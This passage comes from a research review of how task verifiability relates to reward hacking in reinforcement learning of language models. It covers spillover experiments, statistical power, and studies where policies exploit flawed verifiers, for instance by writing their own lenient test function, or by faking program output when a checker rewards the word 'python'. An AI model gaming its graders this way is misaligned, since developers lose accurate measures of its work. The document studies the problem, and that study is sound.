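Researchers cannot easily rule out spillover in advance. Ding and colleagues compared the gradients for mathematics and question answering, which are the directions in which training on each task would move the weights. The two gradients were almost unrelated over the whole network, even though they conflicted in individual parts of it.

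### An experiment with 64 multiplication problems

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied spillover in a model small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. Each of the 64 prompts is a multiplication problem with two digits from 2 to 9, and the possible answers are the 100 strings from 00 to 99. The model is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with about 100,000 parameters. Before reinforcement learning, it gave the right answer 44% of the time.

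For each prompt, the verifier accepts the right answer and one wrong answer, so its false-positive rate is always 1 in 99. Li and colleagues varied how many prompts share the same wrong answer. At one extreme, every prompt has its own, so the verifier might accept 37 for 3 × 4 and 58 for 6 × 7. At the other extreme, it accepts 37 for all 64 prompts. They define a wrong answer's *universality* as the share of prompts for which the verifier accepts it, which here ranges from 1/64 to 1.

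Their main outcome is the *hack fraction*, the probability that an accepted answer to a prompt is wrong, averaged over the prompts. It was 0.128 before reinforcement learning. If training raised the probability of all accepted answers to a prompt in the same proportion, the hack fraction would not change.

To explain why it changes, they used a known decomposition. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, r the reward, and N the number of prompts. Then

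rate of change of log π(y | x) = (1/N) Σ over x′ of Cov[ r(x′, y′), K(x, y; x′, y′) ]

The covariance is over the answers y′ that the policy might give to prompt x′. K measures how much a weight change that makes y′ more probable at x′ also raises the probability of y at x. One term in the sum is the prompt's effect on itself, and the other 63 are spillover from other prompts. If prompts share no weights, K is zero between them and the spillover terms disappear.

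Training on a prompt that accepts 37 tends to make the policy answer 37 more often on all prompts, and training on one that rejects it tends to have the opposite effect. The effect is stronger for prompts where the policy is already likely to answer 37. A wrong answer that few prompts accept should therefore become rarer, while one that most prompts accept can spread. The formula is exact for infinitely small steps of plain gradient ascent, but it is only a guide for most of the runs, which used Adam, a more complicated optimizer.

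The results fit this account. Over ten runs, the average hack fraction after training was 0.025 when every prompt had its own wrong answer and 0.160 when all prompts shared the same one. True accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second.

As a control, Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own parameters, starting from the same probabilities. The hack fraction then hardly depended on universality, rising by 0.003 for each doubling of the number of prompts that shared a wrong answer, compared with 0.018 for the shared policy. Because this control was a table of probabilities rather than a network, they also trained 64 copies of the transformer on one prompt each. The hack fraction rose by 0.002 per doubling for the copies and by 0.021 for the shared policy under matched conditions. Since the copies had the same architecture and starting weights, this is strong evidence that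 sharing parameters caused the difference.

For the shared policy, the upward trend appeared in 10 of 11 combinations of training method and learning rate, and training broke down in the eleventh. It is less certain whether a universal wrong answer ends up more common than before training. At the main setting, the final hack fractions ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, with a median of 0.11, which was below the starting value. At three times the learning rate, the hack fraction rose in all ten runs, by an average of 0.60.

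Another experiment varied universality and the false-positive rate, each over an eightfold range, and measured the change in the log-odds of accepted wrong answers against the right one. Universality explained 43% of the variance in that change, and the false-positive rate explained 12%. The 12% may be specific to the design, which kept the total starting probability of accepted wrong answers constant. When a verifier accepted more wrong answers, each one was therefore less likely on average at the start.

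### What a prompt-by-prompt index misses

In the main experiment, the verifier is equally accurate on every prompt at every level of universality. An index that scores each prompt's checkability separately would therefore give the same result at the lowest and highest universality, but the final hack fraction was more than six times as high at one extreme as at the other.

The same problem affects decisions about which errors to fix. Li and colleagues started with a verifier that accepted one universal wrong answer and 64 separate ones, then compared two repairs that each removed 64 errors. Accuracy after training was 98.7% when they removed the universal answer and 90.9% when they removed the separate ones. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 percentage points.

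A language model's equivalent of a universal wrong answer might be a habit, such as sounding confident, that a grader rewards on many prompts. Two categories could have the same agreement score even if judges make scattered mistakes in one and share a single weakness in the other. If the multiplication result also holds for language models, the category with the shared weakness would degrade more. Its degradation would also depend on the other categories in the training mixture, because training on mathematics prompts whose grader rejects confident wrong answers might weaken the habit in essays too.

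Nobody has tested this on a language model. Li and colleagues planted the wrong answers before reinforcement learning began, and each shared error was an identical string rather than a similar kind of mistake. Still, a study of verifiability could sort the grader's mistakes by type, count how many prompts share each type, and use that count as a predictor alongside the index.

Li and colleagues also warn against a common way of reporting exploitation, the *pooled share*, which divides all accepted wrong answers by all accepted answers. Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of the policy's answers to an easy prompt, and 5% of those accepted answers are wrong. It accepts 10% of the answers to a hard prompt, and half of those are wrong. The pooled share is (0.04 + 0.05) / 0.9, or 10%. If training raises acceptance to 100% on both prompts without changing the proportion of accepted answers that are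 wrong on either, the pooled share rises to 27.5%, because the hard prompt now supplies a larger share of the accepted answers.

In the multiplication environment, this effect alone would raise the pooled share by 0.057. The Scale AI study also pools its exploitation rate over prompts, so the same effect could explain part of the rate's rise. Calculating each prompt's share and then averaging over a fixed set of prompts avoids the problem.

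### How much repeated runs differ

Even without spillover, a category's result in one run may be a poor predictor of its result in the next. The best evidence comes from the 325 training runs on LeetCode programming problems collected in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026). The runs cover 33 *recipes*, each a combination of starting policy, prompts and their order, and settings such as the learning rate. In most of them, the policy could earn full reward by writing its own lenient test function.

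Deng and colleagues define the *onset* of hacking as the first training step where at least half of the sampled answers exploit the loophole. If a run never reaches that threshold, they record its last step. Onset can be closely related to degradation, although it doesn't measure it. In *Countdown-Code*, cheating began around when the true reward levelled off or fell.

The initial hacking rate did not determine onset. One policy that hacked more often before training took longer to reach the halfway mark than one that hacked less. Onset also changed with prompt order, learning rate and the number of answers per prompt, even from the same starting policy. Four prompt orders that Deng and colleagues designed and selected with a simulator delayed onset by an average of 97% compared with four ordinary orders.

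Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) shows that the initial rate can be informative when everything else stays the same. The researchers asked a small model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word in each run.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
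| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

The order is perfect, but there are only six words. A verifiability index might similarly rank categories well within one recipe but fail across runs with different recipes.

Deng and colleagues' simulator tracks the probability that the policy will solve, exploit or otherwise fail each prompt, and it lets outcomes on one prompt affect all the others. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict onset for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted and observed median onsets had a rank correlation of 0.85.

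For comparison, they used real runs to forecast other real runs. They repeatedly split the ten runs of each recipe at random into two sets of five and ranked the recipes by median onset in each set. The correlation between the two rankings averaged only 0.67. In effect, this is how well a study with five runs per recipe would agree with an exact repetition of itself. The median onset also differed between the two sets by an average of 24%.

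The figure of 0.67 therefore reflects the variation between runs more than the quality of the simulator. Even a perfect forecast would correlate with the medians of five runs at only about √0.67, or 0.82, so the simulator did about as well as the noise allows. The Spearman–Brown formula, which relates reliability to the number of repetitions, suggests that rankings from single runs would correlate with each other at only about 0.29. These estimates are rough because they rest on eight recipes and the formula is meant for averages rather than medians. Task categories may also differ from one another more than these recipes did, which would make their ranking more stable.

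Some outcomes vary much less. In *QLPO* (2026), three runs of ordinary training with a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.7% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Answer length varied relatively more, with a standard deviation of 12% of its mean. The timing or size of a decline could also vary more than final accuracy does in successful runs.

Repeating a mixed run reduces the effect of luck but does not remove spillover, which shifts the results in the same direction every time. Five runs with 20 categories each also do not provide 100 independent observations. The number of runs a study needs depends on how strongly the categories' results vary together.

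### Designs that separate the categories

The cleanest solution is to train a separate policy on each category, always from the same starting model, so that no category's training can affect another. This takes a lot of compute. Deng and colleagues' runs with the 4-billion-parameter model took about 49 GPU-hours each, so five runs for each of 20 categories would take about 4,900. Developers also normally train one model on everything, and a ranking of categories trained separately might not hold when they are trained together. In *When Domains Interact*, accuracy on logic puzzles was 88.1% after training on logic alone and 95.4% after training on a mixture with mathematics and science, while accuracy on mathematics was slightly higher after training on mathematics alone.

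Leaving out one category at a time is closer to practice. The experimenter trains one policy on all the categories and then, for each category, another policy on all the rest. If the gold reward for essays falls by 5 points in the full mixture and by 4 points when the policy never trains on essays, most of the decline comes from other categories. But the experimenter has to replace the missing prompts with something, and the choice of replacement affects the result. The policy may also learn the same exploit from two categories, in which case removing only one of them might change little.

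Randomised mixtures are based on a method from social experiments. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) describes a two-stage design in which researchers randomly assign each village a proportion of people to treat, then randomly choose the people. Differences between untreated people in villages with high and low proportions reveal spillover. In a training study, each run would correspond to a village. The experimenter would randomly choose what proportion of the mixture is hard to check, then which categories supply it.

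The method assumes that effects don't cross from one village to another, which is easy to guarantee for separate training runs. Every run also uses a realistic mixture. However, the experimenter needs many runs and must decide in advance which features of a mixture matter. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013) distinguishes the treatment a unit receives from its *exposure*, which also depends on other units' treatments. For an essay category, exposure might be the share of other prompts whose grader rewards the same bad habit. An analysis that counts only the share of mathematics prompts could miss the effect of that shared habit.

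Separate reward models address a different problem: if one reward model grades every category, a single bias, such as a preference for long answers, can make them all decline together. Training a reward model for each category makes such errors more independent, although models trained on the same annotators' verdicts may still learn the same bias. It also leaves each reward model with less data and departs from the common practice of using one general reward model. Most importantly, the categories still share a policy. In the multiplication experiment, spillover came entirely from the policy's shared weights, so separate reward models would not have prevented it.

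The best compromise is probably to train a separate policy and reward model for each category in the main test, then train several policies on the full mixture to see whether the categories decline in the same order. If they don't, the index may still describe how categories degrade when trained separately, but developers couldn't rely on it to predict which ones will degrade in an ordinary training run.

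## How many categories, prompts and runs would a correlational study need?

A study would need about 30 categories to detect a fairly strong correlation between the index and degradation, even if it measured both almost perfectly. With realistic measurement error, it would need closer to 90. More prompts and runs make the result for each category more precise, but they can't make up for having too few categories.

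### Why thousands of prompts can amount to eight observations

Suppose a researcher trains a policy on each of eight categories and measures the decline in gold reward on 1,000 prompts per category. The hypothesis is that categories with a lower index decline more, so the researcher has only eight categories to compare, despite measuring 8,000 declines. If one category is poetry, adding another thousand poetry prompts would give a more precise estimate of its decline, but wouldn't help determine whether it declined because poems are hard to judge or because of something else they share, such as a badly trained reward model.

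*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the same problem in benchmarks whose questions come in groups. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and scores on questions about the same passage tend to be similar. Allowing for this tripled the standard error of the average score, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. If scores within each group were perfectly correlated, each group would count as a single observation. For the relation between categories, each category always counts as a single observation, because its average index is by definition the same for all its prompts.

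The simplest remedy is to average within groups and analyse the averages. *Please Reach Out* (2026), which examines whether language models refer people with mental health problems to professional support, used many rewordings and variations of each symptom. For its significance tests, the team averaged the results for each of the 42 symptoms and treated the averages as 42 observations.

Dividing the categories more finely helps less than it seems to. Suppose a researcher splits eight domains into five subcategories each, and subcategories of the same domain correlate at 0.7, both in their index and in the part of their decline that the index doesn't explain. The 40 subcategories then provide about as much information as 14 independent ones (40 / (1 + 4 × 0.7²)).

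A researcher could instead ask whether the low-index prompts within a category decline more, which would use the thousands of prompts. But the answer may differ from the one found by comparing categories. *Understanding and misunderstanding group mean centering* (Bell, Jones and Fairbrother, 2017) gives an example from schools. Pupils with better past results tend to think more highly of their academic ability, but equally able pupils think less highly of it if their classmates are stronger.

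Something similar could happen with verifiability. Essays might have a lower index than arithmetic and degrade more. Among essay prompts, however, judges might agree most where one answer is simply longer, and the policy might gain most on those prompts by padding its answers. Low agreement would then go with more degradation across categories but less among essay prompts. A developer needs the relation across categories to decide which ones to watch, and the relation within a category to decide which prompts to remove from it.

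### The number of categories

The *Fisher transformation* makes it possible to calculate how many categories a study needs. It converts a correlation r into

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

With n independent categories, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation. A study has 80% *power* if it would find a statistically significant correlation four times out of five when one exists. At the usual 5% significance level, this requires

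n = 3 + [(1.96 + 0.84) / z]²

where z is the transformed true correlation.

| True correlation | Categories for 80% power | Power with 8 categories | Power with 20 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | 11% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 23% | 62% |
| 0.7 | 13 | 49% | 95% |

The size is what matters here, so the table leaves out the minus sign that the hypothesis predicts. Rank correlations need slightly more categories.

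Eight categories are enough to detect only a very strong correlation. If a study of eight finds a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.92, so the true correlation could plausibly be anything from weakly negative to nearly perfect. A correlation across eight categories has to exceed about 0.7 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.5, any significant positive result from a study of this size will therefore overestimate it.

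Kim and colleagues could learn a lot from only 14 reward models because their best benchmark design had a correlation of about 0.97 with overoptimization. There is no evidence that verifiability will predict degradation nearly that well.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents software for analysing small AI evaluations. The software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, a cutoff that is a judgement informed by simulations rather than a mathematical limit. Arawjo also warns against using bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, with fewer than 100 items. The simulations covered comparisons between AI systems, not correlations, but bootstrapping has a further problem in a study of verifiability. Resampling prompts while keeping the same eight categories would give a narrow interval that ignores the main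 source of uncertainty, which is the choice of categories.

### What measurement error adds

The table assumes perfect measurement. In practice, random errors in the index and the outcome weaken the correlation between them, which is called *attenuation*. A measure's *reliability* is the share of its variance that reflects real differences, and if the errors are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of index × reliability of outcome)

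Suppose the reliability is 0.5 for the index and 0.7 for the decline. A true correlation of 0.5 will then appear as about 0.30, and the study will need about 87 categories instead of 29. Tripling the number of judgements for the index would raise its reliability to 0.75, by the Spearman–Brown formula, and reduce the number of categories needed to about 57.

More prompts improve reliability only up to a point. Suppose that true declines differ between categories with a standard deviation of 0.05, that declines on single prompts vary within a category with a standard deviation of 0.30, and that luck in a training run shifts a category's decline with a standard deviation of 0.03. With 300 prompts per category and one run, the reliability of the measured decline is

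0.05² / (0.05² + 0.30²/300 + 0.03²) = 0.68

Tripling the prompts to 900 raises this only to 0.71, while tripling the runs raises it to 0.81. With standard deviations like those assumed here, a few hundred prompts per category are enough, and further improvement has to come from more runs. The actual standard deviations are unknown, so a researcher should estimate them in a small pilot.

Whether to repeat runs or add categories depends on how the policies are trained. In the LeetCode experiments by Deng and colleagues, the reliability of single runs was only about 0.29. If single runs were equally unreliable here, and the index had a reliability of 0.5, a study with one run per category would need about 214 categories to detect a true correlation of 0.5. With five runs per category, it would need about 91. If each category has its own policy, the first design takes about 214 runs and the second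 about 455, so adding categories is more efficient as long as enough distinct ones exist. If one policy trains on all the categories together, each extra run measures every category again, so repetition takes far fewer runs, although spillover between categories remains.

These calculations cover only random error. Arawjo found that significance tests on the raw scores of language-model judges produce too many false positives. For many numerical measures of agreement, the risk of false positives was highest when the judge and the human raters agreed almost perfectly. A judge's bias doesn't shrink as it scores more answers, so a large sample can make a small bias look like a significant effect. Arawjo recommends *prediction-powered inference*, which corrects this bias with a smaller set of human-scored answers and includes the correction's uncertainty in the confidence interval. The expert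 samples at the start, peak and end of training could serve as that set.

### A model with prompts, categories and runs

Analysing category averages is simple, but it discards the relation within categories and treats all averages as equally precise. A *multilevel model* uses every prompt while keeping track of which category and run each result came from. For prompt i in category j and run k, a suitable model is

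D_ijk = β₀ + β_W(V_ij − V̄_j) + β_B·V̄_j + γ·X_ij + δ·Z_j + u_j + w_j(V_ij − V̄_j) + p_ij + r_k + s_jk + e_ijk

These terms describe the outcome and its predictors:

- D_ijk is the decline in gold reward on the prompt between two checkpoints, which are the same for every prompt in the category.
- β₀ is the baseline decline, when all the other terms are zero.
- V_ij is the prompt's index and V̄_j is the average index in its category.
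- β_W is the within-category effect. It shows how much more or less a prompt declines if its index is one unit above its category's average.
- β_B is the between-category effect. It shows how much more or less a category declines if its average index is one unit higher, and the hypothesis predicts that it is negative.
- X_ij stands for confounders that vary between prompts, such as difficulty and length, measured as deviations from the category's average.
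- Z_j stands for the category averages of those confounders, along with confounders that belong to the whole category, such as the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

The remaining terms are random variation:

- u_j is the part of the category's decline that the predictors don't explain.
- w_j lets the within-category effect be stronger in some categories than in others.
- p_ij is the prompt's own tendency to decline more or less than expected in every run.
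- r_k is luck that affects all the categories in a run.
- s_jk is luck that affects one category in one run.
- e_ijk is everything else, including errors by the gold judges.

If each category has its own policy, the categories share no runs, so r_k drops out and s_jk covers all the random variation between runs. A study that keeps agreement, checking cost and resolution delay separate would give each its own β_W and β_B.

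The term u_j stops the model from counting 8,000 prompts as 8,000 observations of the relation between categories. Leaving out w_j would also make the results look too precise. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of published results on automatic marking of short answers, similarly groups results by question, study, model and training method. Its most cautious version lets differences between questions vary from one study or model to another, because a model may mark one question well and another badly.

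The study should estimate β_W and β_B separately rather than fit a single effect for the raw index V_ij. Bell and colleagues show that the single effect is a weighted average of the two and may describe neither. If the index had a substantial effect between categories but none within them, thousands of prompts could pull the average close to zero, and researchers would wrongly conclude that verifiability doesn't matter.

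*Causal Inference With Observational Data and Unobserved Confounding Variables* explains that including the group average protects the within-category effect, β_W, from confounders that are constant within a group, even unmeasured ones. For example, the type of grader can't bias β_W if every prompt in the category has the same grader. Category-level confounders can still bias β_B, so the study has to measure them and include them in Z_j.

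Controlling for confounders takes more categories. With eight categories, a model with a baseline, the index and six confounders would fit the category averages perfectly whatever the data were. In larger studies, each confounder requires roughly one extra category, but controlling for it can also leave a much weaker effect to detect. In the earlier example, controlling for difficulty reduced the correlation between agreement and degradation from −0.5 to −0.14. Detecting a correlation of −0.14 with 80% power would take about 400 categories.

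The category averages are also uncertain because they come from samples of prompts and judges. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) addresses a similar problem in multi-site trials by estimating the site averages and the relation between them together, instead of calculating the averages first and then treating them as exact. In simulations, this method gave the smallest errors in every setting but one, and the gains were largest with few participants per site. A verifiability study would benefit most from it when expert judgements are too expensive to collect in large numbers.

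### Predicting categories that the model has not seen

A significant β_B would not prove that the index is useful, because extra predictors always improve the fit to the data used to estimate them. With 29 categories, seven predictors unrelated to degradation would account for 25% of its variation on average. The better test is to set one category aside, fit the model to the others, predict the decline in the omitted category, and repeat this for every category.

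For an unseen category, u_j is unknown, so the forecast must rely on the average index and the confounders. *How group structure impacts the numbers at risk for coronary artery disease* likewise predicted rates of heart disease at assessment centres left out of the fit, using data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Simple models predicted these rates poorly because some variables had opposite effects between and within groups. Adding group averages as separate predictors fixed this.

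The forecast with the index has to beat simple alternatives:

- the average decline of all the other categories
- a forecast from difficulty alone
- a forecast from the starting gold reward alone
- a forecast from the domain label, which predicts that a new kind of creative writing will decline as much as the other kinds did
- a forecast from all of these predictors together

The domain label may be the hardest simple predictor to beat. Most developers already expect creative writing to be harder to judge than arithmetic, so an index that only reproduces this distinction would add nothing. The researcher should also repeat the test with whole domains held out. The label is useless for those domains, so success would show that the index can help predict degradation in unfamiliar kinds of task.

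The researcher can measure the index's usefulness by how much it reduces the forecast's squared error. If the forecast without the index has a typical error of 0.040 and the forecast with it has one of 0.036, the index removes 19% of the squared error (1 − 0.036²/0.040²). Both forecasts cover the same categories, so the researcher should compare their errors category by category, as Miller recommends when two models answer the same questions.

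An index's forecasts can also be compared with forecasts from repeated runs. Deng and colleagues found that their simulator's forecasts of the median onset of hacking were off by 11% on average, about half the error of forecasts from five real runs. But its advantage was much smaller for early onsets. In forecasting the step by which a fifth of the runs would have reached the threshold, the simulator had a loss of 0.079, compared with 0.083 for the real runs. An index could similarly predict typical declines well but do poorly on the early ones, which developers most want to catch.

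### What to fix in advance

Three components of the index and four measures of decline make 12 possible correlations. If none were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one being significant at the 5% level would be 46%. The actual chance is lower because the measures overlap, but a researcher who chooses among the correlations after seeing the results can still easily find a significant one. Treating all three components as main predictors, with a stricter significance level to account for the three tests, would raise the number of categories needed to detect a correlation of 0.5 from 29 to about 38.

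A preregistration should therefore specify at least the following:

- the formula for the index, including the judges, the pairs of answers they compare, and the treatment of prompts that no later event can settle
- one main outcome, such as the drop from peak to final gold reward in corrected standard deviations, with the peak located on separate prompts
- the checkpoints at which the judges score answers, and the step or KL distance at which the comparison ends
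- the rules for excluding prompts, categories and runs, including what happens when a run breaks down or a category never improves
- the smallest effect that matters, along with the baselines that the index has to beat

The smallest effect that matters should depend on how a developer would use the forecast. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the typical forecasting error by only 13%, and one of 0.3 reduces it by 5%. A developer might reasonably decide that anything below 0.5 is not worth the effort of measuring the index. Setting this threshold in advance also makes a negative result easier to interpret. If a study of 29 categories found a correlation of exactly zero, the 95% interval would run from −0.37 to 0.37, which would rule out a correlation of 0.5 but not one of 0.3. That interval is for the measured correlation, and correcting for attenuation would give a wider one for the true correlation.

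Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded predictions before training in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. They trained policies on two coding environments in which a basic test accepts some wrong answers, called hacks. A stricter test could catch the hacks, but the experiments limited it to checking some of the accepted answers. The researchers studied which answers to check and how heavily to penalize the hacks it caught. About a quarter of the answers were hacks at the start, and each run lasted 40 steps.

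Their predictor was whether training would initially make hacks more or less probable. Each update makes a hack more probable if its reward is above the average for the same prompt, and less probable if it is below. Using about 1,000 prompts and the starting policy, they added up these effects over all the hacks, after applying the planned checks and penalties. They predicted that hacks would make up less than 2% of answers in the last ten steps if the total was negative, and at least 10% if it was positive.

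They recorded such predictions for 16 runs in a dated log before the runs started, and 13 held. The other three ended between the two thresholds. Two runs predicted to fall below 2% finished at 2.19% and 3.44%, and one predicted to stay above 10% finished at 7.9%. Without recorded thresholds, they could easily have counted all three as successes.

The record is less impressive when compared with a simple baseline, which the study did not include. Hacking fell below 2% in ten of the 16 runs, so predicting this every time would have been correct for ten runs. The predictions also concerned ways of auditing answers within two coding environments, so they are not evidence about verifiability or differences between task categories.

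In another preregistered experiment in the log, Li, Wang and colleagues tested an auditing rule that simulations had predicted would work better than a simpler one because it pushed harder against the hacks. The prediction failed, with hacks making up 48% of late answers under that rule and 31% under the simpler one. The direction of the push usually predicted whether hacking would disappear, but its size did not reliably show which of two designs would work better, and a verifiability index would have to rank categories in that way.

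## Can verifiability be varied while the task stays the same?

A researcher can vary verifiability to some extent without changing the task by training two copies of a policy on the same prompts, each with a different checker. Difficulty, prompt length, ambiguity and the policy's starting skill are then identical in both runs, so they can't explain a difference in the results and don't need to be measured. Any difference must come from the checker or from chance, and repeated runs average out the effects of chance. Scale AI made this kind of comparison with a weak and a strong verifier. Programming allows a cleaner comparison because anyone can write more tests for an existing problem.

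### The same problems with weak and strong tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a preregistered experiment by Chuyifei Zhang, uses MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. Each problem has about three tests, and a separate project, MBPP+, generated about 105 more for each. Zhang rewarded one group of policies for passing the original tests (the "leaky" group) and another for passing the extra tests (the "hardened" group). Both groups trained for 400 steps on the same 250 problems, with five random seeds each. Zhang ran the experiment first with a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters and, after registering the criteria for a successful replication, repeated it with DeepSeek and Llama models of similar size.

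Zhang sampled 16 answers per problem from the model before training and ran both sets of tests on them. A problem's *leakiness* is the share of answers passing the original tests that fail the extra ones. If ten answers pass the original tests and four of those fail the extra tests, leakiness is 40%. Leakiness resembles a verifiability index, but it measures the errors of one checker rather than how easily anyone could judge the answers.

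The audit predicted well where wrong answers would earn reward. Zhang counted a rewarded answer as a false positive if it failed the extra tests. Across 216 problems, the share of false positives among rewarded answers had a rank correlation of 0.80 with leakiness, and 0.79 after controlling for difficulty. Without that control, the correlation was 0.81 for the DeepSeek model and 0.70 for the Llama model. In the main Qwen runs, false positives made up 45.9% of rewarded answers on problems the audit had flagged as leaky and 2.1% on the others.

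Yet the weaker tests did little measurable harm. Zhang used the extra tests to score both groups on 292 problems that neither had trained on. The hardened group scored 0.20 percentage points higher (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74), well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Both groups also scored higher than the starting model, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems. The leaky group's training reward was 8.37 points higher than the hardened group's because its tests were easier, not because its programs were better.

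Zhang concludes that the audit predicts "exposure, not final damage". Exposure is how much reward goes to wrong answers, and damage is how much worse the policy becomes. An index could predict exposure almost perfectly without predicting degradation at all.

A simple calculation shows how the two can come apart. Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so that p(1 − q) is the share of correct answers if the checker never rejects one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that reward rises while correctness falls when

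p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while q stays at 15%, correct answers rise from 42.5% to 51%. They would fall only if q rose above 29%. In Zhang's leaky Qwen runs, false positives were 14.5% of rewarded answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, so wrong answers did not displace correct ones.

Zhang's explanation is that training selected mistakes the models already made instead of teaching new ones. Of 11 recurring wrong outputs, 9 were at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'. Runs of 800 steps with the DeepSeek and Llama models also showed no growth in the share of false positives, though the Llama runs had about a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise.

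The experiment found too little damage to show whether better tests prevent degradation. It also used small models and short problems from a single category, and could not reliably detect a gap between 0.2 and 1.5 points.

### Do the audit and the outcome share their errors?

The audit and the count of false positives use the same two sets of tests, which could inflate the correlation between them. For example, one problem asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters in a text. The reference solution for the extra tests has a bug, so the expected answer is wrong in 48 of the 102 tests. For "Aaa", it is 0 instead of 1. A correct program will pass the original tests and fail these 48, so the problem will look leaky before training and add to the count of false positives during training, even if every rewarded program is correct.

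Zhang therefore examined all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the Qwen runs. Only 47.6% were definitely wrong programs (95% interval: 36% to 61%). The rest failed for reasons such as faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits, but these cases were concentrated in a few problems with many records. With each problem weighted equally, an average of 81% of false positives were definitely wrong. The rank correlation of 0.80 also weights problems equally, so faulty tests probably explain only a small part of it. Correlating leakiness with the definitely wrong programs alone would be a better test.

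Another part of the objection is harder to answer. The audit measures the share of false positives before training, and the outcome is that same share during training. Training barely changed it, so the correlation mostly shows that the share was stable. The correlation is useful for deciding which tests to repair, but it is much easier to achieve than a forecast of declining quality.

The result on new problems is less vulnerable. Scoring with the extra tests should, if anything, favour the policies that trained on such tests, yet those policies finished only barely ahead. For the DeepSeek and Llama models, Zhang also rescored the answers, requiring them to pass both sets of tests. This changed the gap between the groups by at most about 0.1 points.

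The small average could still hide damage on leaky problems. Zhang split the new MBPP problems into 47 leaky ones and 81 clean ones. The hardened group finished 1.60 points ahead on the leaky problems and 0.03 points behind on the clean ones. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 0.03 points ahead, but a table and the reported total imply that the group was behind.) The better tests therefore helped 1.63 points more on leaky problems than on clean ones, a comparison called a *difference-in-differences*.

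The causal hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the evidence for it is weak. Zhang chose the split after seeing the data, and five problems accounted for 60% of the gap on leaky problems. With the DeepSeek model, the gap on leaky problems was reversed, at −1.39 points, and with the Llama model it was positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The policies also never trained on these problems, so the weak tests could harm performance on them only through spillover from other problems.

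### Errors that a policy can learn to exploit

Changing the checker can do far more damage if its errors follow a pattern that a policy can learn. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added errors to a perfect checker. *Random* errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, so the policy can't learn to trigger or avoid them. *Systematic* errors depend on another feature of the answer, such as whether it contains a particular word. Both models started with a reward of about 20%, and the table gives their accuracy on new sums after training.

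| Checker | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | OLMo3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
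| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The "Certainly" and "python" checkers differ by one word. With the "Certainly" checker, the models began their answers with that word and then mostly did the sum properly. Once nearly every answer earned full reward, the reward gave them little push to improve further, so accuracy levelled off. With the "python" checker, the models wrote what looked like a computer program and made up its output. Only the "python" runs are clear examples of degradation, because the other runs still finished far above their starting accuracy.

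To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a pattern. They use the perfect checker to score each answer relative to the others for the same question, then average the scores of answers containing the pattern. A negative value means that answers with the pattern tend to be worse than average. They trained 51 further policies, each against a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Among phrases that were common before training, those with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse and those with a positive one led to a plateau.

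Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage did little harm. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, at −0.13 and −0.14. Final accuracy was 2% for "reason step by", which appeared in 12.8% of answers before training, and 89% for "let me verify", which appeared in 5.9%.

A checker that makes fewer errors can lead to lower accuracy after training. The checker that accepted approximate answers allowed errors in both directions. When Egashira and colleagues restricted it to answers on one side of the right value, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but accuracy after training was lower, especially for OLMo. The restricted checker consistently pushed the policy in one direction, either to overestimate or to underestimate. An index that counts how often a checker is wrong would rank these two in the wrong order.

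Random errors are less harmful because they reduce the reward for being right without reversing it. If a checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones, a correct answer earns 1 − a − b more than a wrong one on average. With both shares at 20%, the difference is 0.6 instead of 1, so the policy learns more slowly but still in the right direction. If the shares add up to more than 1, wrong answers earn more on average and the policy learns to give them.

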